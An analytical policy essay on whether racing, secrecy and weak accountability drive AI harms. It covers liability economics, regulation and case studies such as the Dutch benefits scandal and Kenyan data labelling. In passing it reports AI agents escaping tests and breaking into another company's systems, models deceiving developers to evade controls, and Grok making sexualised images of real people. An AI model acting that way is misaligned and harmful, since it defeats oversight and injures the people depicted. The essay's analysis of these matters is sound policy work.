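Researchers conclude from the large differences between companies that disclosure is mainly an organisational choice. IBM disclosed every item assessed about the resources used to build its model, while Midjourney and Mistral disclosed none. IBM's example shows that a company can be open and stay in business, but it doesn't rule out racing as a cause of secrecy elsewhere. IBM put the cost of its model at about $10 million, which is small by frontier developers' standards, so it probably had fewer secrets that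 those developers would want to copy.

The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the Index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues think these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. OpenAI disclosed nothing about the properties of its data or its computing power, yet earned 60% of the points on risks. Racing may explain some of this secrecy, but it does not prevent the companies from publishing safety tests.

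Secrecy can intensify a race, because a developer that doesn't know how advanced its rivals are may overestimate their progress. But in some theoretical models of races, rivals take greater risks when they know each other's capabilities. A developer could avoid this trade-off by reporting failed safety tests to a regulator without telling competitors how advanced its AI systems are.

### When secrecy protects people

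Some information would be dangerous to publish. If a company released the weights of a model able to help with biological weapons, it could never get all the copies back, and users could remove the model's safeguards. A detailed description of how the model helped in a test could give attackers some of the same help. These are strong reasons for people who fear catastrophe to prefer a secretive developer to an open one.

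Keeping a model's weights secret mostly delays the spread of its capabilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that models with published weights match the best closed models about 4.4 months later. Mozilla supports open-source AI, but its estimate is close to the research group Epoch AI's figure of four months. Governments and companies could use this time to repair vulnerable software or improve screening of orders for dangerous biological materials, but if they don't, secrecy only postpones the risk.

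This argument for secrecy does not cover most of what companies hide. Knowing the share of French text in a model's training data, or how many people use the model each week, would not help anyone build a weapon. A company may have commercial reasons to withhold such facts, but it should not call them security reasons.

A developer can also report a danger without explaining how to exploit it. For example, it can tell the public that a model failed a weapons test, give a regulator the details and keep the model's dangerous answers private. Eight of the 13 companies in the Index described how they protect their model weights from theft. Wan and colleagues argue that disclosing this much does little or no damage to security. They note that Anthropic and Google did so too, although both cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

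Confidential reporting can leave people exposed to present harms. If a company tells only a regulator that its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, users may continue to trust it. Secrecy helps protect people from a weapons recipe, but users need to know about the chatbot's dangerous advice to protect themselves from it.

### Four kinds of disclosure

The likely effects of disclosure depend on what a company publishes:

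| What the company discloses | Present harms | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Likely to help find bias, copying and private information | Little effect in most cases; publishing hazardous biological data could raise it |
| Safety test results | Likely to help if the tests cover the harm in question | Likely to lower it if the tests are reliable and dangerous details stay private |
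| Incidents | Likely to help victims and prevent repetition | Likely to lower it if others act on near misses |
| Model weights | Mixed, because both researchers and abusers can use the model freely | Likely to raise it for models that could help with mass attacks, despite benefits for research |

Access to training data matters most to people whose work or personal details a company has used. Researchers can also search the data for gaps and stereotypes that could lead to discrimination. The data would reveal less about a model's dangers, because developers cannot reliably predict new capabilities from the training setup. But full access would let outsiders check whether the developer's test questions were already in the training data. None of the 13 companies disclosed the extent of this overlap, so readers cannot easily tell whether the test results reflect ability or memorization.

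Safety test results help address both present and catastrophic harms only if developers test for both. A report on a model's biological weapons risk does not show whether the model treats Black patients fairly. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), frontier model developers rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks, which cover subjects such as fairness and privacy.

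Outsiders also need to be able to repeat the tests. Of the four companies that published risk evaluations at release, only IBM provided the code and prompts needed to repeat them. An independent body could repeat hazardous tests in private.

The case that disclosure would reduce both present and catastrophic harms is strongest for incident reports. A report can describe a single injured user or an agent that escaped from a test, and other developers can learn from either. But companies would need to report both, so a law would have to define incidents broadly enough to include wrongful fraud accusations, which don't put many lives at risk, and escapes that injured no one but could have become disasters.

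Publishing weights has the least predictable effect on present harms. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to a developer, and researchers can test the model without the developer's permission. Abusers can also run it without supervision, for example to make sexual images of people who did not consent. Published weights also do not reveal how the developer built the model. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A developer can therefore accept the risks of publishing weights and still withhold the information that would help people trace bias or the use of their work.

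## Weak accountability and the limits of liability

IBM disclosed more about its flagship model in 2025 than any other company in the Transparency Index, but people who read those disclosures can't make IBM justify them. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens uses "actor" for the person or organisation that must explain itself and "forum" for the body that can demand the explanation, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. For Bovens, accountability differs from merely giving out information because the actor could face consequences, such as a fine or a ruined reputation, even if the forum never imposes any.

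A forum can call a developer to account before or after anyone is hurt. Before a release, an auditor might ask why the developer skipped a test. If an agent escapes without doing damage, a regulator might demand a report. After an injury, the victim can sue and a regulator can fine the company. Bovens treats accountability as retrospective because the actor explains what it has already done. An audit before release still fits this description, since the developer has to justify the tests it has already run. Timing matters most for catastrophic risk, because a court may not be able to function after a catastrophe and no payment could undo one.

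### Many hands

A forum has to know whom to question. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, argued in 1996 that computers make this harder because many people contribute to a system, a difficulty known as the "problem of many hands". *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, extends the argument to machine learning. The paper explains that several teams write the parts of a system, and those parts depend on other companies' software and machines. When the system hurts someone, the person closest to the accident often did not make the decision that led to it.

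Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model, and a software company (the deployer) builds it into a tool that advises clinics on drug doses. A nurse (the user) follows the tool's advice and poisons a patient. The developer points to its terms of use, which forbid medical advice. The deployer had no access to the training data and told clinics to check every dose. The nurse was caring for 40 patients, and the tool's previous thousand answers had been fine. Any of the three could have prevented the accident, but each has a reasonable defence, so the patient may struggle to get compensation.

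Companies now build products on models that other companies trained, and those models are the work of many people. Cooper and colleagues consider this a technical problem that people can solve, for instance by keeping better records of who built and changed each component.

Nissenbaum also described how people avoid blame by treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, or using terms of service to disclaim liability for software they own. Machine learning makes the excuse about bugs more plausible, because even a good model makes some errors. A developer that announces its skin-cancer detector is right 94% of the time can describe any missed cancer as one of the expected 6%. The developer may still have been careless, for example by testing the detector on too few patients with dark skin.

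Courts can assign liability even when many people contributed to a harm. Bovens points out that a court can hold an organisation responsible as a whole, without first working out which employee did what. In many legal systems, a court can also make each of several companies liable for the full damage. The poisoned patient could then collect from whichever company can pay, and the companies would divide the cost among themselves.

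The involvement of many parties is more of an obstacle to accountability for present harms than for some feared catastrophes. Present harms often involve a system that has passed from a developer through a deployer to a user. However, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had both built them and set them to work, so it was obvious whom to question first. The same would be true of a catastrophe that began inside a frontier developer, but not of an attack by someone who had stolen a model or misused one that others had adapted.

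### Who is exposed and who is responsible

Experts largely agree on who should answer for AI risks, even though many companies and people are involved. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, people answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of others. This one ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Experts rated only those of the 24 risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

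The experts rated users and other affected people as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, but at most moderately responsible for dealing with it. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models, governments, regulators and standards bodies. They also rated the developers as moderately to highly vulnerable, mainly because of lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations.

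Other industries have the same gap. Airline passengers can't inspect an aircraft, so they rely on its manufacturer and on regulators. Saeri and colleagues argue that mandatory standards, enforcement and liability bridge the gap in such industries, whereas the equivalents for AI are new or missing. They also warn of an "accountability sink", in which many organisations share responsibility and none of them acts. Their survey used a single rating for who could deal with a risk, who should, and who causes it, so a high rating for governments doesn't mean that governments cause the harm.

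The experts also estimated how severe the harm from each risk would be by 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", started at about one million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society. "Competitive dynamics", the study's term for racing, was among the most severe risks. The experts' average estimate of the chance that it would cause catastrophic harm was 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) if companies and governments added no new safeguards, and about 7% if they made "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts.

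These figures are judgments, and their accuracy is doubtful. The experts specialise in AI risk and may worry about it more than others do. Even with pragmatic safeguards, they gave all 24 risks, including toxic content, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Some of these estimates seem unrealistic. The $100 billion threshold also includes purely financial disasters as catastrophes. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, although for much deadlier events, such as the death of 800 million people.

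The fall from 16.6% to 7% suggests that the experts think racing can be made much less dangerous, but it doesn't show which measures they think would achieve this. Saeri and colleagues left "pragmatic" vague to avoid steering the answers, so one expert may have imagined a treaty and another a few more safety tests.

### What liability can make a company pay

Liability makes a company pay for harm that its victims would otherwise bear. Strict liability makes it pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was, while a negligence rule makes it pay only if it took less than reasonable care.

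Suppose a frontier developer has $50 billion in assets and is strictly liable. One of its products has a 10% chance of causing $100 million in damage through bad medical advice. Another has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that does $5 trillion in damage.

| | Medical advice | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | 10% | 0.1% |
| Damage | $100 million | $5 trillion |
| Expected harm | $10 million | $5 billion |
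| Most the developer could pay | $100 million | $50 billion |
| Expected payment | $10 million | $50 million |
| Payment as a share of harm | 100% | 1% |

Liability gives the developer some reason to prevent the catastrophe, since the expected payment of $50 million is five times what it expects to pay for the medical advice. But that payment is far too small to make the right precautions worthwhile for the developer. A measure that halved the chance of catastrophe would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm, so it would be worth taking even if it cost $1 billion. The developer would save only $25 million in expected payments, so liability alone would give it no reason to spend more than that.

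Liability suits present harms for other reasons too. The victims are usually alive to sue, a court can hear their cases, and similar harms happen often enough for companies and insurers to estimate their cost.

Liability still misses many present harms. If faulty software costs 10,000 people $500 each, the total is $5 million, but hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to recover $500. Unless the victims can sue as a group, the company may pay almost nothing.

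### The judgment-proof problem

Someone who can't pay all the damages they owe is "judgment-proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell (1986) showed that a person with $30,000 will treat liability for $100,000 as if it were liability for $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

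In Shavell's model, a company chooses its level of care, with cost x. Care lowers p(x), the chance of an accident. If the accident would do harm h, the total cost to society is

x + p(x)h.

This cost is lowest when one more dollar of care would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm. But a strictly liable company whose assets y are worth less than h has a lower expected cost,

x + p(x)y.

The developer stops spending on care when one more dollar would reduce its expected payments by only one dollar. That dollar would still prevent h/y dollars of expected harm. In the catastrophe example, h/y is 100, so the developer would not spend another dollar even to prevent $99 of expected harm.

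A negligence rule reduces the problem, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. Suppose a court would expect the developer to take a $40 million precaution that halves the chance of catastrophe. Under strict liability, the developer skips it, because it lowers the expected payment from $50 million to $25 million, a saving smaller than its cost. Under negligence, the developer takes it, because it lowers the expected payment to zero. But if the precaution cost $200 million, the developer would skip it under either rule, although it would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm. A negligence rule also requires a court to know what reasonable care is, which may be difficult when developers don't know how to make a model safe.

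One of the remedies Shavell considers is to make companies insure themselves against the harm they might cause. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) explains that this tends to make companies more careful if insurers can observe how careful they are, because careful companies then pay lower premiums. If insurers can't observe it, insured companies may take less care than uninsured ones because they no longer risk their own assets. An insurer can check whether a developer guards its model weights, but models are opaque, so it is hard to judge whether one will stay under control. It is also hard to imagine insurers covering $5 trillion in damage.

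A government could instead require companies to have enough assets to pay for the worst accident. But this would exclude companies that could pay for the *expected* harm, and a $5 trillion threshold would exclude nearly every AI developer. The threat of prison might influence executives whose companies can't pay, though Shavell notes that criminal punishment is expensive for society.

Direct safety regulation seems the most promising of these remedies for catastrophic risk, because a company has to comply before an accident, regardless of its assets. But a regulator can require only the precautions it knows about. And a company that follows every rule doesn't pay for the remaining risk, so it may still build systems that are not worth that risk.

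### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes using lawsuits over smaller harms to make developers pay for catastrophic risk. A developer would owe punitive damages, on top of compensation, if its system caused a harm it could pay for and the same conduct had risked a catastrophe it could not pay for. It would then pay for the risk after a near miss, before any catastrophe happened.

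In the catastrophe example, about $5 billion of expected harm goes unpaid. If the chance of a near miss were 20%, punitive damages of about $25 billion, half of the developer's assets, would make its expected payment match that harm. If the chance were only 1%, the damages would have to be about $500 billion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. For a risk this large, Weil's proposal therefore works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes.

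American law would also have to change. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil wants them to be available without proof of malice or recklessness. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, a developer might owe at most about $90 million in punitive damages, less than 1% of the $25 billion in the example.

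Courts would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen, and their experts might disagree as widely as the results of the Delphi study and the forecasting tournaments do. Large awards would also give companies a strong reason to conceal near misses, and some already disclose incidents months late. Some near misses would injure nobody who could sue, and a catastrophe might come without warning.

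The proposal would also help only some of the people AI systems injure now. A family wrongly accused of fraud would receive no extra damages, because the accusation is not a near miss for a catastrophe. Punitive damages would reduce both present and catastrophic harms only where an incident that injures someone is also evidence of catastrophic risk.

### Where the law stands

Lawsuits have begun to address present harms from chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide that February. He had been using Character.AI, the company's app for conversations with invented characters. Garcia also sued the founders and Google, which had rehired them and licensed the company's technology.

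In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead, including claims against Google. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

The case shows that a family can get past the first legal obstacles and that a court may let claims proceed against more than one company in the supply chain. But the case settled, so no jury decided whether the app had contributed to Sewell's death. The companies faced a consequence but didn't have to explain their conduct at trial, so other developers learned little about how much care the law requires. A verdict in the Raine family's case against OpenAI could resolve more of these questions.

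The European Union has stronger powers to act before a harm occurs. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with worldwide annual turnover of $40 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion.

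The strictest of these rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Under the Act, systemic risk includes threats to public safety and fundamental rights, so these rules can cover both catastrophic risk and some present harms. But much of the protection against discrimination is in separate rules for "high-risk" uses, such as deciding who gets a loan or welfare benefits, and the EU has postponed those rules until December 2027 or later.

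California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mostly about catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Large frontier developers must publish their safety plans, and the law protects employees who report such risks. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.002% of the assets of the developer in the example.

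SB 53 also requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to a state agency. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. If nobody is hurt, an incident counts only in narrower cases, such as when a model deceives its developer to get round its controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore not have to report that its agent broke into another company's files, even if the incident was a near miss.

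Illinois's SB 315 will add audits of frontier developers from 2028. Such audits mainly target catastrophic risk and could expose a company that ignores its own safety plan. They would do little to help a family accused of fraud because of software that no frontier developer made.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September 2026, also provides for outside auditors, along with internal controls and a committee of each company's board. It addresses the dangers of very powerful systems rather than wrongful accusations or discrimination. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. By Bovens' standard it could still create some accountability, since a company that broke its promise might suffer bad publicity, though bad publicity is a weak deterrent if breaking the promise lets the company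 win the race.

Most of these preventive measures apply to the companies that build the most capable models. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that other large companies in most countries have no confidential channel for reporting AI risks or incidents, beyond existing rules for events such as cyberattacks. Yet banks, hospitals and employers that use AI cause many present harms. People they harm may have to rely on lawsuits, or on older laws against discrimination and unsafe products.

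### What large companies say about AI risks

Saeri and colleagues also looked at which risks companies acknowledge when few rules govern what they disclose. They studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random sample of 100 from the next 900. They used a language model to search 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, for statements about the 24 risks from the Delphi study, and people checked the results.

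Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. The researchers put the share at 62% among the largest 1,000. Discrimination was the most commonly acknowledged risk, which 41 of the top 100 mentioned. None of the 100 mentioned competitive dynamics, and only two mentioned AI systems that act against human goals. Of the 13 of these companies that develop general-purpose models, 11 acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged this kind of misalignment.

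Saeri and colleagues suggest that companies report risks to their own finances and neglect those that fall on the public. The results fit this explanation, since people can sue a company for discrimination but not for taking part in a race. Companies did acknowledge some of the risks that the experts considered most severe, with 35 of the top 100 mentioning weapons and cyberattacks. That finding fits too, because a cyberattack can be expensive for the company it hits.

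The sample misses some of what AI companies have said about racing. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written about competitive pressure in their safety policies, but they were left out because neither was a listed company when the researchers drew the sample in December 2025. A company may also manage a risk without mentioning it, or mention one and do nothing about it. Of the top 100 companies, 71 described some measure to reduce AI risks, but they rarely said which risk it was for, so an outsider can't tell whether the measure is adequate.

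Reporting requirements can change what companies do. Saeri and colleagues cite research on British listed companies, which cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government required them to publish the figures. Emissions are easier to report than AI risks, because anyone can compare one year's tonnes with the next. A company could repeat the same paragraph about losing control of AI in every annual report without making its systems safer. A reporting rule for AI would therefore have to require information that an auditor can check, such as which tests the company ran, their results and what the company did about the failures.

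## Present harms with other causes

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused families of fraud. Brauner and Chan partly blame competitive pressure for the scandal, although the authority had no competitors. A law requiring AI companies to report their safety tests would have done little for these families. The removal test points to other causes for the scandal and for several other present harms.

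### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for those with the lowest incomes. It pays in advance and calculates the exact amount later, so parents sometimes have to repay some of it. From 2013 to 2019, the tax authority's benefits agency used a "risk classification model" to choose which applications to check.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains how the model worked. Its developers trained it on past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. It scored each new application on several dozen factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The agency approved low-scoring applications automatically and stopped payments to the parents with the highest scores while an official reviewed their files. The official could not see why a score was high, but could label the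 parent a fraudster. Brauner and Chan exaggerate a little when they write that the authority "replaced human judgment with AI systems", because officials made the accusations and the model influenced whom they investigated.

The worst damage came after an official found a mistake, and some families lost their homes. The agency read the benefits law as requiring a parent who had not met every condition to repay the entire benefit. If a parent had received €15,000 and failed to pay €300 of her own share of the costs, the agency would have demanded the full €15,000, while a proportionate rule might have recovered a few hundred euros. If a parent labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, the agency assumed without checking that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused to let her pay in instalments.

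By the end of 2025 the government had recognised as victims 43,753 of the 69,577 parents who had applied, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a progress report on compensation. The average award was about €40,400. The total is only a rough measure of the harm. In July 2026 the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) acknowledged that press reports of possible overcompensation had rightly raised questions in parliament.

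The total also doesn't show how many parents the model selected, because officials found some parents in other ways. For example, after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian citizens, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. Amnesty International calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal.

### What the inquiries blamed

A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. A second inquiry investigated why, and the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, published its findings in 2024 as *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"). The report blamed badly designed laws, officials who treated mistakes as fraud, judges who failed to protect parents, careless budget cuts, and politicians and journalists who pushed for harsher policy. The risk model is one of eight cases in its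 chapter on the use of personal data.

The dates also suggest that the harm did not depend on the model. The agency made its first large demands for repayment, with serious consequences for families, between 2008 and 2010. It then began checking anyone who claimed more than €20,000 a year in benefits, a much simpler rule than the model. The poorest parents get most of their costs back, so they were the most likely to exceed the limit. According to the Tweede Kamer inquiry, 82.3% of the group selected as the highest risk had a family income under €20,000, compared with 7.3% of other applicants. About 21% of the group were not Dutch citizens, compared with 4.5% of other applicants. Without the model the agency might have wronged fewer parents, but nobody can say how many fewer. The finance ministry's files did not include the model's results, and the inquiry could not reconstruct how it had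 worked.

The model's launch does look like a race. On 21 April 2013 a television programme reported that people from Bulgaria were defrauding the Dutch benefits system. Four days later, senior tax officials decided to speed up work on a model that the consultancy Deloitte had presented to them that month. They had it developed, tested and running by the end of a four-day weekend. Staff chose the risk factors from experience, and nobody tested whether those factors predicted fraud or assessed the effect on privacy.

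Racing is supposed to cause skipped checks like these, but here the pressure came from politicians and the media. Racing is one of several causes of haste, and ending it would not have changed what happened that weekend.

The authority was also under pressure to save money. Brauner and Chan say it acted "in the name of efficiency", and it had to recover enough from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its new detection methods, which rewarded accusations whether or not they were true. But if this counts as "competitive pressure", the term applies to every public body with a budget, and a rule against racing would not remove that kind of pressure.

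Opacity made matters worse, because parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Better explanations would have helped those who could supply a missing document, but a parent who knew exactly what small mistake they had made would still have lost in court. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law for years. Judges in Rotterdam repeatedly ruled for a milder reading, and the Council overturned them every time.

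In October 2019 the Council of State abandoned the harsh reading of the law, although the law itself had not changed. If it had done so earlier, many parents would have owed far less, whatever scores the model gave them. Weak accountability therefore explains much more of the damage than racing or opacity does.

The agency did answer to parliament, which wanted it to be tough on fraud, and it complied. More scrutiny from the same politicians in 2013 might have made it harsher. Parents lacked a forum that would judge how the agency had treated them.

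Other public agencies without competitors use similar systems. The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* reports that agencies in Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia use algorithms to look for benefit fraud, and that these algorithms seem to flag some groups disproportionately.

### Surveillance that works as the buyer wishes

The Dutch model was probably bad at finding fraud, and proper tests might have stopped it. Tests are less useful when a system does exactly what its buyer wants and that use is harmful.

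A 2022 New Orleans ordinance allowed police to use facial recognition only to identify particular suspects in certain serious crimes, and required them to report its use to the city council. The Washington Post (2025) revealed in *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* that officers had received live alerts since early 2023. A private network of cameras compared the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people and sent any match to officers' phones. The alerts contributed to dozens of arrests, but the police left them out of their reports to the council. The police chief paused the alerts in April 2025 while her department checked whether they were legal.

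A false match by a facial recognition system can lead to a wrongful arrest, and a more accurate system would reduce that danger. But even a perfectly accurate system would scan the face of everyone who walked past, including people not suspected of anything. Many people consider that a harm in itself, and better accuracy makes the system more attractive to the police.

This case shows little sign of racing. A nonprofit, Project NOLA, ran the cameras, and the police were not competing with another city. Secrecy mattered because residents and councillors could have objected two years earlier if they had known. Accountability was weak in practice because the police could ignore the reporting rule for so long without consequences.

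Without either of these drivers, the unlawful alerts would probably have stopped sooner. Live surveillance might still have continued lawfully, because councillors responded to the revelations by considering an ordinance to permit it. A police force that answers to voters will stop watching people only if enough voters object. The people it watches most may be a minority, so, as in the Netherlands, accountability to a majority may not protect them.

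### Sexual deepfakes made by users

In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt counted almost 35,000 downloadable image models that people had adapted to depict one identifiable person. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, and 96% of the models depicted women. Many were intended for making sexual images without the person's consent. Anyone with about 20 photographs of a woman and a good home computer can make such a model in around 15 minutes.

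Secrecy would have made this abuse harder, because people adapt the models used for it from general image generators, such as Stable Diffusion, whose developers published the weights. The models' opacity hardly matters, because the user gets the picture he asked for and nobody needs an explanation of how the model produced it.

Racing played some part. The company Stability AI helped to release Stable Diffusion in August 2022, a few months after OpenAI had announced a rival image generator. But university researchers had developed much of the method, and Stability's founder said the computing power cost about $600,000. A university or a group of enthusiasts could have paid for that without any race, perhaps a year or two later. Ending the race now would not remove the copies already in circulation.

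Accountability is weak because the people who make the images are often anonymous, and the sites that host the models had little reason to fear consequences. But in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies and new laws, Civitai, the largest host of these models, banned those that depict real people. Two months later, 404 Media (2025) reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that users had uploaded thousands of them to Hugging Face.

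Holding hosts accountable makes the models harder to find, which probably deters casual users, but determined abusers can keep using copies they have already downloaded. The remaining harm comes from people who want to humiliate or exploit someone. Such people did this with stolen photographs and editing software before image generators existed.

### The workers who label data

AI developers need people to label the examples their systems learn from, and social media companies need people to remove abusive posts. Both often hire contractors in poorer countries. One of these contractors, Sama, did both kinds of work in Nairobi.

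In late 2021 Sama agreed to label descriptions of child abuse, torture and murder so that OpenAI could train a filter for its language models. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour to Make ChatGPT Less Toxic* (TIME, 2023) reported that OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour and that the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. Sama said the fee also had to cover its other costs.

Competition cannot explain much of that low pay. The contracts were worth about $200,000, enough for 16,000 hours of work at $12.50 an hour. Paying the workers an extra $2 an hour would have at least doubled their wages without delaying anything. It would have cost about $32,000, a trivial sum for a company in which Microsoft had already invested $1 billion. The work ended in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's launch set off the present race between chatbot makers. Wages were low because jobs in Nairobi were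 scarce and OpenAI's contractor could find workers at that wage.

Sama's moderators for Facebook suffered worse. *More than 140 Kenya Facebook moderators diagnosed with severe PTSD* (The Guardian, 2024) reports that a hospital psychiatrist examined moderators who were suing Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta. The diagnoses are stronger evidence than an anecdote, but they don't show how common PTSD is among all moderators, because he made them for the lawsuit and the moderators had volunteered to be examined.

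Secrecy contributed. Some moderators say nobody told them what the job involved before they took it, and a full description would have helped those who could afford to refuse. Accountability was weak mainly because Meta set the task but a contractor hired the workers. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it, but in September 2024 the Court of Appeal disagreed and let the cases go ahead.

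By then some of Meta's moderation had moved to Ghana. The Guardian reported in *Meta faces Ghana lawsuits over impact of extreme content on moderators* (2025) that lawyers were preparing similar claims for workers at another contractor there. Holding a company accountable in one country may therefore move the harm to another. Even if every country enforced decent pay and proper counselling, people would still have to look at the worst material, and some of them would suffer from it.

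### How the drivers compare

| Harm | Racing | Opacity | Weak accountability | What would remain without all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch fraud accusations | Absent; politics caused the haste | Present, made it harder for parents to defend themselves | Strong; the highest court upheld a ruinous rule | Mistakes, and harsh penalties if the law clearly required them |
| Live facial recognition in New Orleans | Little sign of it | Secrecy present | Strong; police ignored a reporting rule | Surveillance that the law allows and voters support |
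| Sexual deepfakes | May have brought the tools forward | Published weights made abuse easier | Strong for users, and for hosts until recently | Abuse with copies people already have |
| Data labelling and moderation in Kenya | Explains little of the low pay | Secrecy about the job present | Strong; contractors shield their clients | Low wages where jobs are scarce, and some distress |

Weak accountability is the only driver that contributes substantially to all four harms. Racing plays little or no part in any of them, and openness, rather than secrecy, contributed to deepfakes because publication gave abusers the tools. Someone who wanted to reduce these harms should therefore start with accountability.

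This result is less impressive than it looks for two reasons. The cases were likely to make racing look like a weak cause, because it was a doubtful explanation for all of these harms from the start. A set of chatbot launches would make racing look more important. Weak accountability is also easy to find in hindsight, since any harm that lasts for years can be called a failure to hold somebody responsible.

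A fairer test is whether conduct changed when a body with power over the actor stepped in. The Dutch court's reversal ended the all-or-nothing reading, and payment companies got Civitai to remove its models. Both changes are decent evidence that accountability made a difference, though part of the harm from Civitai's models moved to another site.

### Racing at one remove

A defender of the shared-causes claim could reply that public agencies' suppliers race even if the agencies themselves do not. In 2012 the Dutch benefits agency invited Capgemini, Deloitte and McKinsey to present ideas before it chose Deloitte. A consultancy that raised too many doubts might have lost the contract. Deloitte did not carry out a privacy assessment because it assumed this was the agency's job.

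But the agency, not Deloitte, decided to launch the model in a weekend. In 2016 Deloitte noted that the agency was not retraining the model regularly and did not understand its scores. If the agency had demanded proof that the model treated foreign citizens fairly, Deloitte and its rivals would have had a reason to compete to provide it.

The reply is stronger for data work now than it was in 2021. *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (The Guardian, 2025) describes workers who check chatbot answers under increasingly tight time limits. Google needs those checks sooner to keep up with its competitors. Racing may therefore worsen the exploitation of data workers, even if it did not cause it originally.

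The link to racing is stronger still for deepfakes made with a company's own chatbot. In late December 2025, people on the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women and children in photographs. *Grok floods X with sexualized images* (Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2026) estimates from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, though not all of them necessarily showed real people without their consent. xAI was trying to catch up with larger rivals, and a permissive image tool was one way to attract users. The link is inferred but plausible.

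OpenAI and Google were in the same race but had stricter rules about such images, so competition did not force xAI to allow them. xAI still had the same competitors in January, when it tightened its limits after regulators opened investigations and two countries blocked Grok.

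## Catastrophic risks with other causes

Suppose only one developer in the world can build advanced AI, and it has no deadline. It publishes its test results and incident reports, withholds only its model's weights and details that would help attackers, and answers to a competent regulator that can stop its work at any time. The developer builds a system more capable than people at every kind of intellectual work. Racing, institutional secrecy and weak accountability are all absent, so any catastrophic risk that remains must have another cause.

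Even without racing, secrecy and weak accountability, AI models would remain opaque, because developers can't make them understandable simply by deciding to. A system that nobody understands could still fail. Criminals could still misuse a system that works, and governments could still fight over it.

### Whether a careful developer could wait

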